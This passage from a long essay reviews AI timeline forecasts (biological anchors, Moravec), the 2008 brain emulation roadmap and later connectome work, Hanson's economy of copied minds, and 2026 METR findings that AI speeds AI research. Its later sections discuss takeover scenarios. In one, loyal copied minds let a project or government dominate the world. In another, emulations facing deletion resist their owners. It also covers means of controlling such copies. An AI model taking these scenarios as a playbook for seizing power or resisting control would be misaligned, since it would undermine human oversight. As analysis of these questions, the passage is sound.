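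| Neural network, long horizon | Examples last months or years | About 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of natural selection | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's probabilities that each anchor is about right. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even 10⁴¹ would not be enough.

To turn this into a forecast, Cotra gave each anchor a probability distribution over possible values and took the weighted average. She almost ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, about what the largest training run of 2019 had used, and reduced the probability of values up to 10²⁷. She reasoned that if so little computation were enough, some company would probably have done it already. She then projected falling chip prices, better algorithms and larger budgets, and calculated the probability that somebody could afford a sufficient run in each future year. Her central estimate was the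 early 2050s.

The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft of the report. His main criticism, quoted in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, was of its "ecumenical" approach. The anchors are rival theories of what makes intelligence take so much computation, and the weights that combine them rest on one person's judgement. Cotra acknowledged that the weights depend on intuitions that may differ from person to person.

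### Whether the comparison can fix a date

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in a December 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that a brain and an AI would use computation so differently that the amount one uses is no guide to the amount the other needs. As a comparison, he noted that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer. He also argued that the computation needed depends on the algorithm, and that forecasters cannot know which algorithms people will invent. Scott Alexander was less certain in his review of the dispute on Astral Codex Ten, which he titled *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work*.

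One defence of the anchors is that they were meant to limit the range of reasonable answers, not to fix a date. Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* makes this defence while conceding most of the weaknesses that critics had found. The amount of computation the brain uses should be enough for engineers who find a learning method as good as the brain's, and they may need less if better methods exist.

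This is a reasonable argument for an upper limit, but the lowest limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, could be too low. A child starts with a brain that evolution has already designed, so that figure leaves out much of the work. The figure for evolution includes that work, but Cotra put it almost twenty orders of magnitude beyond what anyone could reasonably afford in 2020, so it does little to narrow down the possible dates.

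The biological anchors do not set a minimum for the computing power AI would need, because a better algorithm could always need less. Byrnes, for instance, expects a future design to need very little, and nothing in the biology rules this out. Cotra based her minimum on an argument about what companies would already have done if less were enough.

### How the forecasts compare with the record

Moravec's forecast of computer prices has held up well. In *Mind Children*, he expected 10¹³ operations per second for $10,000 by 2020 or 2030. Carlsmith lists a chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020 and could do about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, ten times as much. To meet the 1998 forecast, the price had to fall by another factor of ten by 2030. (An instruction and a FLOP are not quite the same thing, so the comparison is rough.)

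But a chip as fast as Moravec's estimate of the brain did not give anyone a machine as capable as a person. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, many of them considerably less. The 2020 chip would take about 32,000 years to do 10²⁶ FLOP. Moravec had foreseen that "big computers at the factory" would do the training and that makers would then copy the results into many robots. He suggested that a factory computer might be 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's. A computer 1,000 times as powerful as the 2020 chip would still need about 32 years, so companies use many thousands of chips at once. They can justify the expense because they can run so many copies of the trained model, which Moravec left out when he asked who would pay for "one ersatz-human".

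10²⁶ FLOP is surprisingly low compared with Cotra's anchors. It is about a hundred human lifetimes of computation, which is less than her adjusted lifetime anchor and within the range she had given less weight. The ceiling does not cover every model. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that Anthropic's wording does not rule out its largest models having used more.

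The 2026 models are not clearly "transformative" in Cotra's sense either, since the world economy is not growing by 30% a year. But they do speed up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes most of the speedup to AI's help with the research.

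Better algorithms may explain much of the gap. Cotra's figures were for the algorithms of 2020, and she expected the requirement to fall as algorithms improved, possibly below 10²³. Kaplan says better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts models and tests on a single scale and estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Six years at that rate would lower the short-horizon anchor by a factor of about 47,000, from 10³¹ to about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

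That is close to what companies now use, but it depends heavily on the rate. At an earlier estimate of three times a year, the same anchor falls only to about 10²⁸. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* reports that the computing power needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. One commenter objected that this result comes mainly from a few models whose developers had used a great deal of computing power to make up for inefficient algorithms. Even at the sixfold rate, the medium- and long-horizon anchors, which together had almost half of Cotra's weight, still require far more computing power than companies now use.

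The amount and quality of a model's initial training are also a weaker guide to its abilities than they once were. Kaplan compared models on an index of their abilities and on their pretraining loss, which measures how badly they predict text before any further training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 142.5 on the index and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than either, yet scores 137. Much of the difference came from further training by reinforcement, and nobody could have predicted the size of that gain from an estimate of the brain's speed.

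The brain was also a poor guide to the order in which abilities would arrive. Moravec expected social interaction to be among the last human abilities that machines would match, along with walking and skilled use of the hands. But language models could hold a fluent conversation years before any robot could match a person's skill with their hands.

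## The 2008 roadmap for copying a human brain

Moravec's forecasts assumed that somebody would eventually write software as capable as a brain. He also described a way to copy an existing mind into a computer. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) imagined a robot surgeon that replaces a conscious patient's brain with software, about 100 neurons at a time. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989) gives a fuller version, adapted from *Mind Children*, in which the surgeon works down through the brain in thin layers.

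The patient lies awake beside a computer. The surgeon rests a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the surface of her brain, and they record the chemistry of the top few millimetres and the pulses passing between the neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements to write a program that models the layer. The program receives the same inputs as the living tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until its signals match the tissue's almost perfectly. While the patient holds down a button, electrodes replace the tissue's signals to the rest of her brain with the program's. If she notices no difference, the surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the tissue and goes on to the next layer. Eventually her skull is empty, her old body dies, and she opens her eyes in a new one.

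Moravec wanted to persuade people that they could survive this. The patient never loses her train of thought, so there is no obvious moment at which she dies. He held that a person is a pattern and a process, and that the material carrying them does not matter, a view he called "pattern identity". A message is still one message however many copies a printer makes. He accepted that killing one of two copies after they had lived apart for a year would be murder. But the button cannot show that he was right about survival, because if the program sends the same signals as the tissue, the patient will report no difference whether or not anything has been lost.

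Moravec's story is more useful as a description of an engineering job. The surgeon knows a great deal about how brains are built but has to reproduce only how each small piece responds to its inputs.

### Simulation and emulation

In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom tried to work out what copying a brain would take in practice. They worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which held a workshop on the subject on 26 and 27 May 2007. Hanson attended, along with neuroscientists and specialists in scanning, computing and nanotechnology. The workshop left aside ethics, economics and the question of whether a copy would be the same person.

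The roadmap that came out of it distinguishes a simulation, which reproduces what a system does, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes. Suppose a system has a state *x* that changes from moment to moment according to a rule *f*, and produces an output *O* that depends on its state:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t)),

where *I* is the input. A second system simulates the first if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs, within some tolerance. It is an emulation if its states also change according to *f*, apart from a relabelling of the states. A program that looks up every sum in a long table could simulate a pocket calculator. To emulate the calculator, the program would have to carry out the same steps.

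No copy of a brain could meet the strict definition for long. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny difference at the start can grow until the copy and the original are doing different things. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested a softer standard, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise. A copy that meets this standard will behave as the original might have done.

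*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) keeps the distinction between simulation and emulation and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it did not. In 1986 Moravec had proposed something like the diary model, a computer worn like a pair of glasses that watches its owner for years, learns to predict every response and takes over when the owner dies. He counted it as another way to transfer a mind, but under the 2008 definitions it is only a simulation.

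Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguished degrees of success. A "species generic" emulation would behave and learn like a human being, but not like any particular person. An individual emulation would keep most of one person's memories and skills. They listed harder standards, such as doing that person's job, being conscious or being the same person, but confined their analysis to standards a laboratory could check.

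### The assumptions

The plan works only if several things are true:

- A computer can calculate everything in brain activity that affects behaviour.
- Researchers need to understand the brain's parts and how they interact, but not the brain as a whole.
- Some level of detail between single atoms and the whole brain is sufficient.
- Researchers can understand the parts at that level well enough to model them accurately.
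- Somebody can build a computer that is able to run the model.
- The model needs a brain and some of the body, but not all of it.

Whether an emulation would be conscious is a separate matter, and one could be useful without anyone settling it.

Most of the plan depends on the assumption about detail, which Sandberg and Bostrom called scale separation. An engineer who emulates an old computer tracks its bits and ignores the electric currents in its circuits, because small variations in the currents do not change the bits. In a turbulent fluid, small details cannot be ignored this way, because small eddies can alter the whole flow. If brains are like turbulent fluids in this way, emulation is probably infeasible.

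The roadmap cites an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it had sensed. Very small events can therefore affect behaviour, but the experiment does not show that a model needs detail finer than the neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom expected to find the necessary level of detail by trial and error, emulating small pieces of nervous system at different levels and comparing them with the real tissue.

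### From tissue to a running model

Moravec's surgeon works on a living brain, but Sandberg and Bostrom thought a living brain would be hard to scan in enough detail, and based most of their plan on a dead one. Technicians would preserve it chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph every slice under a microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide, so the workshop's consensus was that each point in the images should measure no more than 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

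Software would then turn the images into a model. It would correct distortions, fill in damaged areas, follow each cell from slice to slice and find the synapses. It would also have to identify each cell's type and estimate quantities that the images do not show directly, such as the strength of each synapse. The model would consist of a database of the brain's parts and mathematical rules for how each kind of part changes over time.

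Finally, a computer would run the model, connected to a simulated body in a simulated world or to a robot. Sandberg and Bostrom expected this to be one of the less demanding parts of the project. A model of the human skeleton with 200 bones already ran on an ordinary workstation, and they estimated that a world convincing to all the senses would need several hundred trillion FLOP per second. Video game graphics might be enough for early tests, but a person who had to live in such a world would probably find it confining. New emulations might also need time to learn to use their bodies.

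The computing power needed to run the brain itself depends on how much detail the emulation needs. The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum physics. In an informal poll, most people at the workshop chose levels 4 to 6. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought the first emulations might have to track the states of individual protein complexes.

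| Level | What the model tracks | Storage (terabytes) | Computing (FLOP per second) | When $1 million buys the computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking network | Each neuron's firing and each connection | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 to 2042 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also voltages, currents and ion channels within each cell | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 to 2068 |
| 6. Metabolome | Also the concentrations of about 100 chemicals | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2044 to 2087 |
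| 10. Single molecules | The position and speed of every molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111 to 2201 |

For level 5, Sandberg and Bostrom divided the brain's cells into 10¹⁵ small compartments. Each takes about 1,000 FLOP to update, and the model updates it 10,000 times a second, which gives 10²² FLOP per second. Each compartment has ten changing quantities, and at one byte for each quantity the model fills 10¹⁶ bytes, or 10,000 terabytes. (Their inputs for level 4 multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the figure in their table. The correction would delay those dates by about four to six years.)

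The earlier date in each range assumes that computing power per dollar grows tenfold every 3.7 years, as it had for supercomputers. The later date assumes the trend for ordinary computers, which is tenfold every 6.4 years. A billion-dollar project could start 11 or 19 years sooner, depending on the trend. The roadmap concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century.

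The price of computing has since fallen at a rate between the two trends. Carlsmith lists a $10,000 chip from 2020 that could do about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so a million dollars bought roughly 10¹⁶. The supercomputer trend would have reached that level in about 2012, and the trend for ordinary computers in about 2029.

Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was probably enough to match what the brain does. Emulating the brain at levels 4 to 6 requires between a thousand and ten billion times as much, because the computer has to reproduce the brain's internal processes as well as their results.

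### Why copying looked more predictable than AI

Sandberg and Bostrom thought the extra computing was justified because it could take the place of a theory of intelligence. Like Hanson in 1994, they argued that people could copy a brain without knowing why it thinks. Their example was rhythmic activity that some neuroscientists believe helps the brain combine sensations into a single object. If the rhythms matter and arise from the properties of neurons, a correct model of the neurons will produce them, even if the programmers have never heard of the idea.

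*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* says that researchers need some theory to know which data to collect, and that they need to understand behaviour well enough to test the result. That is much less understanding than an AI programmer seemed to need in 2008, when nobody could explain how to write a program with common sense.

Emulation therefore had a clearer goal than AI. According to the roadmap, AI had no "clear metric of how far we are from success". With emulation, researchers could count the neurons they had scanned and work up from a worm to an insect, a mouse, a larger mammal and a person. They could also train an animal before scanning it and check whether the emulation remembered the training. On his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson welcomed the roadmap and called emulation the most likely route to AI.

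The roadmap's goal was clear, but Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged that it was hard to predict when anyone would reach it. Their forecasts were about computers, which companies would keep improving for other customers. They thought the rest of the work, including handling large amounts of tissue and measuring what each synapse does, was much harder to forecast because few people were working on it and few others would pay for it. They also listed the risk that another technology, such as AI, would overtake emulation.

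### The worm and the limits of a wiring map

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. If a wiring map and computing power were enough to emulate a brain, somebody should have emulated the worm long ago. The roadmap noted in 2008 that researchers lacked detailed electrical measurements of the worm's neurons, probably because the cells are so small.

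According to Zanichelli and colleagues, by 2025 there were about ten maps of the worm's nervous system, and models with simulated bodies could reproduce some of its basic behaviours. But no laboratory had recorded more than about half of the worm's neurons at once. Zanichelli's team rated models of several animals on ten scales, and no model scored highly on all of them.

A connectome is basically a very large table in which each entry gives the number of synapses from one neuron to another, and sometimes whether they excite or inhibit the receiving cell. As Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the table leaves out how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it and how readily each neuron fires. Electron microscope images also show little about which chemicals a synapse uses or which receptors and ion channels a cell has. Other chemicals spread through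 the tissue and change how whole groups of neurons behave, but the connectome does not show where they are acting. It also leaves out the rules by which connections strengthen or weaken as an animal learns.

Moravec's surgeon can avoid much of this difficulty by comparing the program with living neurons and adjusting it until the two agree. A brain that has been preserved and sliced has no activity left to compare with the program. Researchers could instead record an animal's neurons first and map its brain afterwards, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that data of both kinds from the same individual are extremely rare. Even good recordings may fit many different models, so researchers also need to switch neurons on and off and see what changes.

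Nobody has yet recorded 90% of the neurons in any animal at once with enough precision to see each cell fire. Young zebrafish are transparent enough for researchers to see into their brains with a microscope and record from about 80% of the brain, but the usual method takes only 1 to 30 readings a second and misses many individual firings.

### A complete fly

The fruit fly is the largest animal with a complete adult connectome. In 2024, a Princeton-led consortium published a map of a female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. Software traced the cells through the images, and correcting its mistakes took 33 person-years. Two maps published in 2026 join the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* describes the first, published in June by Harvard and Princeton. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central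 nervous system* describes the second, published in September, which covers a male fly with more than 166,000 neurons.

Sandberg and Bostrom judged that the computers of 2008 could already simulate a fruit fly's brain. Researchers did not finish mapping the brain's wiring until 2024, so the delay came from missing data rather than hardware.

The best-known model built from the 2024 map is crude. Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same properties. Each one adds up its incoming signals, which gradually leak away, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The strength of a connection is the number of synapses multiplied by a constant, which the researchers found by trial and error and used for the whole brain. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to neurons that respond to taste in real flies and that a fly needs to start feeding.

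This is modest evidence for scale separation, since a model at about level 4 got a real circuit roughly right. The result may not apply to people. Mineault points out that fly brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring determines much of what they do, whereas much of what a mammal's cortex does comes from learning.

In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulated fly brain to an existing virtual body from a Swiss laboratory. The brain model had about 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses and came from the work of Shiu, now a senior scientist at the company. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes a video in which the fly stretches its legs, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. The article also mentions a 95% accuracy in predicting motor behaviour, but that figure is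 for the 2024 model, which had no body, so it does not measure how well the virtual fly moves.

The link between brain and body was the new part, and Eon had not released it when The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* appeared. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how much of the movement comes from the brain model and how much from the way the company translated the model's signals into motion. Eon's video shows grooming and drinking, which any fly does. The roadmap's test for an insect was whether the emulation could learn and whether it remembered what that particular insect had learned before the scan, and the video shows neither.

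After the release of the male connectome in September, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing *Doom*, trading cryptocurrency and slicing blocks in the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. Mineault examined the projects whose code he could find. The *Beat Saber* fly had learned one track and could not play others, and it made little use of what it saw. In other projects, the programmers had trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, and that controller could have learned the task with almost any network underneath. He concluded that "we have not uploaded flies", and that getting an intact connectome to run the whole loop from the senses to movement was still a research problem.

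### Mice and people

The largest volume of mouse brain that researchers have mapped densely is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software found the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. People have fully corrected the reconstructions of 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

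Computing is no longer the main obstacle to simulating a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified model of the whole mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which a single modern chip can supply, and one to two terabytes of memory, more than one chip holds. Researchers have run networks approaching the human brain in size on large clusters of chips, but these were hardware tests with simplified neurons, and nobody has a human connectome to put into such a network.

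The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to about $100 per neuron for recent zebrafish projects. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that a full mouse connectome might take 17 years and that correcting it by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, now thinks about five years and $100 million would be enough. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, he credits a method that swells the tissue so that its fine structure is visible under ordinary light microscopes, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and an AI program from Google that corrects the tracing.

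Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years. Even by Schons's optimistic estimate, no one will have a complete map of a mouse's brain to copy by then.

A human brain has over a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's. Images of a whole human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), two or three times what the roadmap estimated. Schons expects the first human emulation within the next few decades, but not the next few years, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts it a few decades away. Both estimates are only just compatible with the roadmap's "before mid-century".

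Language models were writing software and answering questions on almost any subject before anybody had emulated a worm to the roadmap's standard. Sandberg and Bostrom were right that companies would keep making computers cheaper, but developers used the computers to train neural networks. Like emulation, training doesn't require a theory of intelligence, because a developer can train a network without knowing how it answers a question. Text was also far easier to collect than images of brain tissue. Developers earned money from their improvements at every stage, while a half-finished brain map interests mainly neuroscientists. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

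## Hanson's economy of copied minds

The Oxford workshop on brain emulation left economics aside. Hanson had been writing about the subject since 1994, and in a 2008 comment on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he said that almost nobody else had detailed opinions about what emulations would do to society. His argument starts from the fact that an emulation is a file and can be copied. Raising and training another contract lawyer takes more than twenty years, but anyone who has an emulated one needs only another computer to run a copy.

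### Why wages would fall

Hanson thought the emulated lawyer might agree when someone offered to pay for a copy of her, if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. That would depend mainly on whether its wages covered some minimum standard of living. Even without savings, a copy whose wages were well above the minimum could borrow the price of its computer and body and still be glad to exist while it paid off the loan.

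Suppose, for illustration, that emulated lawyers earn $100,000 a year, that running one costs $6,000 a year, and that one of them would be content with another $4,000 to live on. She has reason to keep agreeing to be copied. Each copy adds to the supply of legal work and slightly lowers its price, and the copying stops when the wage falls to $10,000. A lawyer who insists on at least $50,000, emulated or not, loses her job well before then.

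Even if most people refuse to be copied, a few willing lawyers can supply the whole market, as long as there are too many of them to collude to keep wages up. A large share of the profession would then be copies of one person.

Hanson expected total wealth, including land and company shares, to rise even as wages fell. People who owned shares in the firms that lent to emulations could stop working and keep getting richer. People whose only asset was their salary would lose out, so he advised readers to diversify and governments to tax emulations and compensate the losers. He opposed banning emulation because computers would keep getting cheaper during the ban. When emulation came, the first few dozen people copied might then fill nearly every job before anyone else had a chance.

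Competition would also change what emulations cared about. Lenders would look for capable people who valued life even when it was hard, because their copies were the most likely to repay. They would also favour people who did not much mind when a copy ran out of money and lost its computer. Such a person might see this as no worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much. In the long run, Hanson expected the most successful families of copies to be those that invested best, whether in more copies, new skills or leisure, rather than those that copied themselves recklessly.

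### Many projects and no single winner

In *Emulations Go Foom*, a post of 22 November 2008, Hanson described how companies might bring about this economy. Once a project with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups try. Most run out of money within a decade. Eventually one group produces an emulation that is clearly sane and cooperative, but running it costs far more than hiring a person.

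News of the success attracts enormous investment. Hanson could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he expected that rivals could follow the leader's approach, and he doubted that its lead could be much more than a year. The leader tries to make its emulation cheaper by leaving out details of the model while checking that the emulated person stays sane. Hanson expected this to cut the cost quickly by several orders of magnitude, after which further savings would be hard to find.

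In Hanson's scenario, a company starts selling emulations when they become cheaper than workers in some profession. That company may not be the one that made the first emulation, and a third may be the first to make them very cheap. The most successful company might earn trillions of dollars, and its home country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. But Hanson did not expect anyone to take over the world, because he thought knowledge of each improvement would leak to competitors, as it had among farmers and industrialists.

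The whole economy would grow faster, since factories could produce workers as quickly as they produced computers, and those workers could design better computers. Based on his later growth models, Hanson suggested that the economy might double every few weeks or less.

Hanson expanded the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). Fitch notes in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Hanson, that he gave it less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being completely accurate. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), was willing to grant that emulation would work but said the book's reasoning "simply isn't very rigorous".

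The scenario also assumes that emulation arrives before other human-level AI. In his talk *The Age of Em*, Hanson explained why he expected progress on designed AI to be slow. He had asked researchers with at least twenty years' experience how far their field had moved towards human ability in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10% of the way, with no sign of speeding up, which would put the goal two to four centuries off. This was a poor basis for a forecast because it assumed a constant pace, and within ten years AI was speeding up AI research.

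### Copies of one loyal person

Carl Shulman, who later wrote about emulations as a visiting fellow at Yudkowsky's institute, replied to *Emulations Go Foom* the day it appeared. He thought Hanson had overlooked what the leading project could do with copies before it sold any.

The project could choose skilled people who shared its aims and copy them. It would then have millions of experts who started out wanting the same things, instead of a few thousand with mixed motives. They could buy up computers in several countries, lobby governments and build a cartel more united than any before. A government could go further by testing copies of its most loyal experts in staged situations, examining their simulated brains directly, and replacing working copies with fresh ones from the original file before their loyalties drifted.

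Hanson answered that a company seeking profit would choose people to copy for their sanity and earning power. He said these people would not be unusually loyal, and copying them would not make them more loyal. "Ever watch twins fight, or ideologues fragment into factions?" he asked.

Shulman doubted that an American or Chinese president would let a private firm release a technology that would push wages below human subsistence and upset the military balance. Hanson replied that governments already let companies develop most electronic technology with little regulation. He saw emulation as another way of cutting costs, no more likely than most to let one winner take everything.

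### Researchers who improve themselves

In a longer post the same day, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman argued that the leader's advantage would compound. Once a copy of one of the project's engineers costs less than a human engineer's salary, the project can run copies on every computer it can get. Each improvement to the emulation software lets the same computers run more copies.

He set out the relationship using three quantities. The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years spent so far on improving the design. The hardware, *h*, is the amount of computing available, which he treated as fixed in the short run. The efficiency, *e*, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on *s*. Knowledge therefore grows at the rate

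ds/dt = h × e(s).

The simplest case is *e* = *ks*, where *k* is a constant, so that doubling the knowledge doubles the number of researchers on each computer. Then *s* grows exponentially, from its starting value *s*₀, as

s(t) = s₀e^(hkt),

where the *e* on the right is the mathematical constant 2.718. The doubling time is ln 2 / (*hk*), and ten times as much hardware makes it ten times shorter.

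Suppose a project has built up 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge and can run 10,000 emulated researchers. They would initially add to that knowledge at a rate of 100% per year, so *hk* is 1 per year and the doubling time is 0.69 years, or about eight months. With ten times the hardware, the doubling time would be 25 days.

But each time knowledge doubles, efficiency may less than double or more than double. The table compares three possibilities for the same project, with *k* chosen so that all three start at the same rate.

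| Efficiency | First doubling of knowledge | Second | Third | First doubling with ten times the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = k√s | 9.9 months | 14.1 months | 19.9 months | 30 days |
| e = ks | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 25 days |
| e = ks² | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | 18 days |

If efficiency grows only with the square root of knowledge, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. If it grows with the square, each doubling takes half as long as the last. The equation then gives infinite knowledge after exactly one year, so in practice the project would hit some physical limit before then.

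Shulman thought that steady doubling would need a very particular relation between efficiency and knowledge, and that a tenfold increase in hardware above the level for steady growth would set off an immediate explosion. His equation does not quite support the second claim. Extra hardware speeds everything up by the same factor, so the square-root project would still slow down, but ten times sooner. Hardware could change the outcome if it grew along with knowledge, for instance if the project spent its earnings on more computers. Shulman suggested that a secretive company could raise money by selling music, books and games made by its emulations, without revealing who made them.

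Hanson predicted that ways to reduce the computing an emulation needs would be easy to find at first and then hard, which corresponds to an *e*(*s*) that rises steeply and then flattens. In that case, growth would surge and then slow. The surge could still be very large, since a thousandfold reduction would let the computers that ran 10,000 emulated researchers run ten million. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could reduce the computing that much without understanding how the emulation worked, and thought that anyone who did understand it could also make the emulation smarter.

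### Whether wealth gives an advantage in research

Hanson thought Shulman's argument contained a basic economic confusion. A company that can make emulations for less than their selling price becomes rich, but wealth does not make it better than others at finding the next improvement, and anyone else with money can pay for research too.

Yudkowsky objected that the company with the cheapest emulations would get the cheapest research. Hanson answered with opportunity cost, which is what someone gives up by using a thing one way instead of another. If an emulated engineer costs $10 a day to run but would rent for $300, a company that keeps her for its own research gives up $300 a day. A rival would pay the same $300 to rent a similar engineer, so the company that owns her has no advantage.

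This is correct if emulations are for sale. Shulman was describing the period before anyone sells them, when a rival has to hire people instead. He also thought the leader would have good reason to wait, because selling emulations would risk losing control of the design. Another participant, James Miller, pointed out that investors would lend to a rival they expected to catch up, so lack of money need not hold it back, although a loan would not give it the design.

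The dispute is therefore largely about how long the leader can keep its design to itself and how much it can do in that time. Hanson's estimate of a year's lead does not settle the matter. In the example with *e* = *ks*, a year multiplies the project's knowledge by 2.7, which a rival might well make up, but with ten times the hardware, a year multiplies it by about 22,000.

### Obedience and eviction

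On 23 November, Shulman argued against Hanson using Hanson's scenario. He imagined millions of copies of a programmer called Alice working in Google's data centres, all experts in one programming language. A new language replaces it, and copies of Bob, who know the new one, offer to do the work for less. The Alices can no longer pay for their computers, so Google is about to evict them, which will kill them.

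If emulations resist their fate, they may find allies among the many others who expect the same, and the owners of capital could lose everything. If they reliably submit, somebody must have found a powerful way to control them. Shulman argued that a government could use the same kind of control to build a united workforce and take over the world.

Hanson replied the next day that people in poor societies had often accepted early death, slavery and extreme inequality, and that most of those societies were not totalitarian. He also suggested that companies could introduce new versions gradually so that no large group became obsolete at once, or promise retired emulations a slow, cheap life in virtual reality. They could even let other copies of the same person own the computers and decide when to switch them off. He did not know which of these measures would work best but was confident that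 something would. The measures might prevent revolts, but a government with stronger methods of control might still use those methods.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, extended the idea of a united group. He defined a "superorganism" as a group of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Such a group could save an emulation when she was rested and at her most productive, then start a copy from that file for each short task and delete the copy once the task was done. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Emulations who feared deletion would not agree to it, so groups whose members accepted deletion could outbid them for computers.

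Superorganisms could also keep agreements that individuals could not. Two hostile countries could send joint teams of inspectors to check that neither was developing dangerous technology, then restore the inspectors to an earlier saved state so that they took no secrets home. Shulman saw this as a possible way to prevent ruinous competition, though a government could use similar methods to make a dictatorship permanent.

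In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson questioned whether sharing values would be worth the drawbacks. Copies who do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learn into one mind. A group that kept returning to a single saved version would lose much of this learning and innovate less. He thought property rights and contracts could provide most of the same benefits, since an emulation could agree, before she was copied, to end her life when she could no longer pay for it. He concluded that organizations of emulations might at most be somewhat larger than human ones.

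### AI models that do AI research

AI developers now use copied workers to improve the next generation of copied workers, although these workers are language models rather than copied brains. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, based on benchmark scores alone, the pace was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

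According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. METR also warned that the benchmarks may exaggerate the real improvement because they cover tasks that are easy to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

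This is the kind of feedback Shulman described, but it is weaker than his equation implies. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same amount. Research also requires experiments, which take time and computing power, and Shulman's equation leaves them out.

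One change of pace cannot show whether the next doubling will be faster or slower than the last. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without human help, less than a year away. That would require the gains from each round of research to hold up. METR foresaw no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times.

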